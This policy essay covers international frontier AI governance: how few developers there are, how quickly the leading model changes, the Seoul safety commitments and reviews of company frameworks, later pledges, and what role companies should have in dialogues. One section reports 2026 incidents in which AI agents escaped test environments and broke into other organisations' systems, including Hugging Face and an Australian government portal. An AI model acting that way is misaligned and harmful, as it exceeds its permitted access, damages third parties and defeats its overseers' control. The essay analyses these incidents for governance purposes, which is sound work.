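A dialogue needs few participants to cover the frontier. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that international governance can focus on five to ten companies because frontier training needs huge, expensive and visible data centres. He also compares the supply chains for AI hardware and nuclear technology. Each type of equipment on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI hardware have only one to three.

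The list stays short only for the newest abilities. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. Two governments and five companies could probably agree on how to handle a new ability faster than 193 states could, but they might have only four months before many others had something similar. Epoch AI's index measures general ability, so a particular dangerous skill could spread faster or slower.

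Having so few developers leaves governments with few sources of information. Belfield notes that until recently they learned of a new frontier model only when the company announced it or chose to tell them beforehand. Some governments now have agreements with developers. In June 2026 South Korea's AI safety institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI on exchanging technical information and developing ways to evaluate AI. *S. Korea Forges AI Security Alliance with OpenAI* (2026) lists South Korea as the fourth country with such a partnership, after the United States, Britain and Japan. Most countries have no such partnership, and a memorandum leaves the company free to decide how much it shares.

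At the Seoul summit, developers promised to give trusted actors, such as their home governments, details they would not publish. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (Wilhelm, 2025) lists this disclosure among the pledge's expected outcomes. Since the leading developers are all American, the promise mainly benefits the US government.

The American government also has the most power to act on what it learns. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its public release in June 2026. The EU can keep a model out of its market, but it can't make an American company stop developing one. In a multilateral dialogue, most governments therefore depend on both the companies and the United States.

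### Seven new leaders a year

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch index for about a year after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and half of the leading models held it for no more than about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*. OpenAI's o1 had the longest run in the lead since GPT-4, at a little over three months.

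About seven such spans pass between the sessions of a body that meets once a year. About ten fit in the 16 months between the New Delhi and Geneva summits, and fifteen would fit in the two years that the WTO's working groups had before their review.

These figures somewhat exaggerate how much there is to discuss, because a new leader may be only slightly better than the old one. OpenAI's computing power is a cruder measure but less sensitive to small differences between models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, during which governments held two summits.

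The pace also affects testing. Suppose an institute receives each leading model on the day of its release and takes eight weeks to publish its results. More than half of its reports would describe a model that another had already overtaken. The reports would still be useful because people still use older models, but ministers would not learn much from them about the frontier. Testing before release avoids some of the delay but requires the company's cooperation.

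Specific tests are a poor subject for annual negotiations because they stop distinguishing between models once most models pass them. Numerical thresholds, such as limits on training computation, also go out of date, but careful wording can help them last. For example, OpenAI's safety framework compares the help a model gives a novice in making a biological weapon with the help available from 2021 tools, so the standard does not loosen as ordinary AI tools improve.

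The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has another solution. According to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, companies that sign the code must define at least one level of risk that their model has not reached (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). If a model reaches the highest level on its company's list, the company must add another, and no new negotiation is needed.

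Reporting duties and contact points last much longer. A requirement to report within a day that an AI agent has entered someone else's network would apply equally to models built in 2026 and 2028. If the official who answers the alert changes jobs, a replacement can be named without a summit. A body that meets once a year would do better to agree on such duties and leave the tests to the institutes, which can revise them as often as necessary.

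### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others joined later, and there are now twenty signatories. Each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025.

A company would set thresholds in its framework beyond which a risk was intolerable, and explain what it would do if a model reached them. It promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). Ministers never produced the thresholds they had planned in Seoul, so the only ones to come out of that summit are those companies chose for themselves.

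The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked the sixteen original signatories after the deadline. It found that six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The group's press release, published in Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), lists Mistral, Meta and xAI among the companies that had not fully met the commitments.

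By December 2025 twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. The deadline seems to have had most of its effect by the time it passed, since an earlier version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* already listed all but Nvidia's. The companies without a framework included all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) and Mistral in France. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

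*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

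| Date of evidence | What the reviewers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Whether 16 original signatories had kept the pledge | 6 fully, 4 in part, 6 fell short |
| December 2025 | Whether 20 signatories had published a framework | 12 had |
| December 2025 | How well those 12 frameworks met 65 criteria | From 8% to 34%, with a median of 18% |
| June 2026 | Safety frameworks at nine large developers, some of them not signatories | From B− (Anthropic) to F (DeepSeek and Mistral) |

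The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since nuclear operators have had decades to develop their practices and AI companies only a few years. METR gives a more favourable picture because it records only whether a framework mentions a subject. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight for halting its development. These findings are compatible, because a company can promise to stop without saying exactly when or who would decide. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. They also caution that a document may not reflect what a company does.

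The Future of Life Institute reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases because competitors might not pause. The Seoul text's sentence about stopping makes no exception for cases where competitors continue. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) attributes this kind of weakening to competition, since each company that relaxes its standards gives the others a reason to follow. A dialogue that meets once a year can do little about this if companies may revise their frameworks whenever they like.

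### Did the pledge cause the frameworks?

The pledge drew on the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). In those three cases, then, the companies influenced the governments rather than the reverse.

The other nine frameworks came later. Several, including Meta's and Amazon's, appeared in the last days before the Paris deadline. The pledge probably explains that timing, though these companies might eventually have published something without it. All twelve companies had signed the pledge, but a company that already planned a framework would also have been more willing to sign.

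A study of another pledge suggests that the type of company matters a great deal. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on promises they had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the six highest scores and averaged 74.4%, while the other ten averaged 40.7%. All six later signed in Seoul and published frameworks. Of the other fourteen Seoul signatories, six published frameworks. The association's technical guides may have helped its members, but most of the six are also large companies with safety teams and reputations to protect.

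Law has since become a stronger reason to have a framework. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must give their frameworks to the AI Office. California requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million for violating it, though Stelling and colleagues find it unclear what would count as a violation. The Future of Life Institute notes that five American companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes corporate practice as moving from voluntary commitments towards specific requirements.

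The pledge probably led some companies to publish a framework sooner, but it had little effect on those with no other reason to write one. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published one as of June 2026.

Its larger effect may have been on legislation. Velasco and colleagues credit the summits' commitments with giving the EU's code a platform to build on, and California's law followed in 2025. This is some of the best evidence from the AI talks that a non-binding promise can prepare the way for binding rules. But the rules came from the EU and an American state, and their drafters could have copied the three earlier frameworks without the Seoul summit.

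### Questionnaires and newer pledges

The G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. The OECD opened a reporting scheme in February 2025 and publishes companies' answers to a standard questionnaire about how they apply the code. About twenty organisations took part in the first round.

Because all the companies answer the same questions, readers can compare companies, or one company's answers over several years, more easily than frameworks that each company designed for itself. The questions are mostly about a company's practices, which change more slowly than its models. But the OECD does not verify or grade the answers, so a company with poor safeguards could make a good impression by writing well about them.

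Later pledges have covered different subjects. In New Delhi in February 2026, AI companies promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to test those systems in more languages, according to Hindustan Times' *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI* (2026). The statistics could help governments plan for changes in employment, and the pledges suited a host that wanted to talk about development, but they place no limits on dangerous models.

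On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of six companies signed an accord with President Trump that is closer to the Seoul pledge. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and a board committee to oversee everything. Independent oversight of this kind was largely missing from the frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored. The accord creates no legal duty, though the signatories accept in it that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

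Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III and became public in December 2026. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the principles commit developers to a "human-centred approach". Outsiders could track the Seoul pledge because it required a specific document by a specific date, but they will find it harder to determine whether a company's approach is human-centred.

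### How news of accidents travelled in 2026

By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models went beyond their intended limits, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The dates of these events show how long a government might wait for information.

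OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese company, the American government would have had no explanation to give Beijing for at least a week after the break-in ended. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed its first three cases, from evaluations that went back to April.

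OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had gained access to an Australian government portal, and it told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. California's reporting law would not necessarily have helped, because the state office that receives companies' reports has no duty to tell the Australian government.

Australia had signed the Bletchley Declaration and helped to found the institute network, but neither gave it a right to a prompt warning. A small group of governments could agree that any member that learns of such an accident will tell the affected country within a day. This agreement would not shorten the developer's delay in reporting the accident, which only a contract or a domestic law could do.

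The disclosures are probably incomplete. Companies may have warned some governments privately, and those that disclose most can look worse than those that disclose nothing. A developer with no reported accidents may have had none, failed to notice them or chosen not to report them, and a foreign government usually can't tell which. Participants in dialogues should be careful about ranking companies by the number of incidents they report, since this would reward companies for not reporting them.

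### Where to seat the companies

| Role | What a company can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Member | Help to set the agenda and take decisions | ITU's AI for Good Global Commission |
| Observer | Attend and speak, but not decide | UN Global Dialogue |
| Invited expert | Answer questions on a particular subject | Executives' lunch with G7 leaders in Évian |
| Absent | Try to influence governments at home | US–China AI dialogue |

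Velasco and colleagues want leading developers in the core group of the AI summits, but suggest making them observers if governments prefer to keep membership to themselves. Full membership makes the most sense when the aim of a dialogue is to get promises from the companies, since a chief executive who attends can make one on the spot. Governments can discuss export controls or military uses more freely when no company is present.

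The main objection to including companies is that they will steer the agenda. They know more about the models than most delegates do, and they have an interest in discussing rules that they already follow or that would burden their rivals more. They can also afford to send people to every meeting, which many governments and campaign groups cannot.

The ITU's new commission has more than forty members, including heads of state, UN leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE, but nobody from civil society or universities, according to *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, helped present the commission in Geneva in July 2026. An open letter to the ITU's head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, objected that governance "cannot be shaped solely by state and corporate perspectives". Sonia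 Livingstone, a child safety researcher who signed the letter, argues that groups working with vulnerable people are the first to hear when AI harms those people.

One reply is that the commission has little power to capture. Its task is to expand access to AI, build trust and narrow digital divides, and it cannot make rules. It is modelled on a broadband commission that the ITU and UNESCO set up in 2010, and a quarter of the world's people are still offline. Another reply starts from the view of Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, that binding global rules are essentially unachievable at present. That leaves national rules and the policies that companies apply to users everywhere. If company policies govern what people experience, their writers should hear from governments directly.

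The second reply is stronger, but it also supports the critics. When a company's policy takes the place of a law, the people it affects can't object through a parliament, so they need a seat more. The need for technical knowledge also doesn't fully explain the commission's membership. None of the companies Stokel-Walker names is among the five developers in Epoch's estimates, although Amazon and Microsoft build advanced models. The two governments with the most influence over frontier AI, those of the United States and China, are also absent from the commission.

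Excluding companies from a dialogue would not end their influence, because delegates would still rely on what the companies choose to publish. Companies and states can also shape the technical standards that determine which models count as safe. In Geneva, the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology led an effort to build a testing system on an ITU standard, and a coalition that included Huawei and Thales backed a group on verifying the identity of AI agents. Governments need their own testers and independent scientists to check such work, whether or not companies take part in the dialogue.

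Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they could support slowing or pausing frontier development if their competitors, including those in China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute points out that they have not defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Developers could supply evidence and advise a dialogue on which triggers are measurable, but governments would have to choose an independent party to decide whether a trigger has been met.
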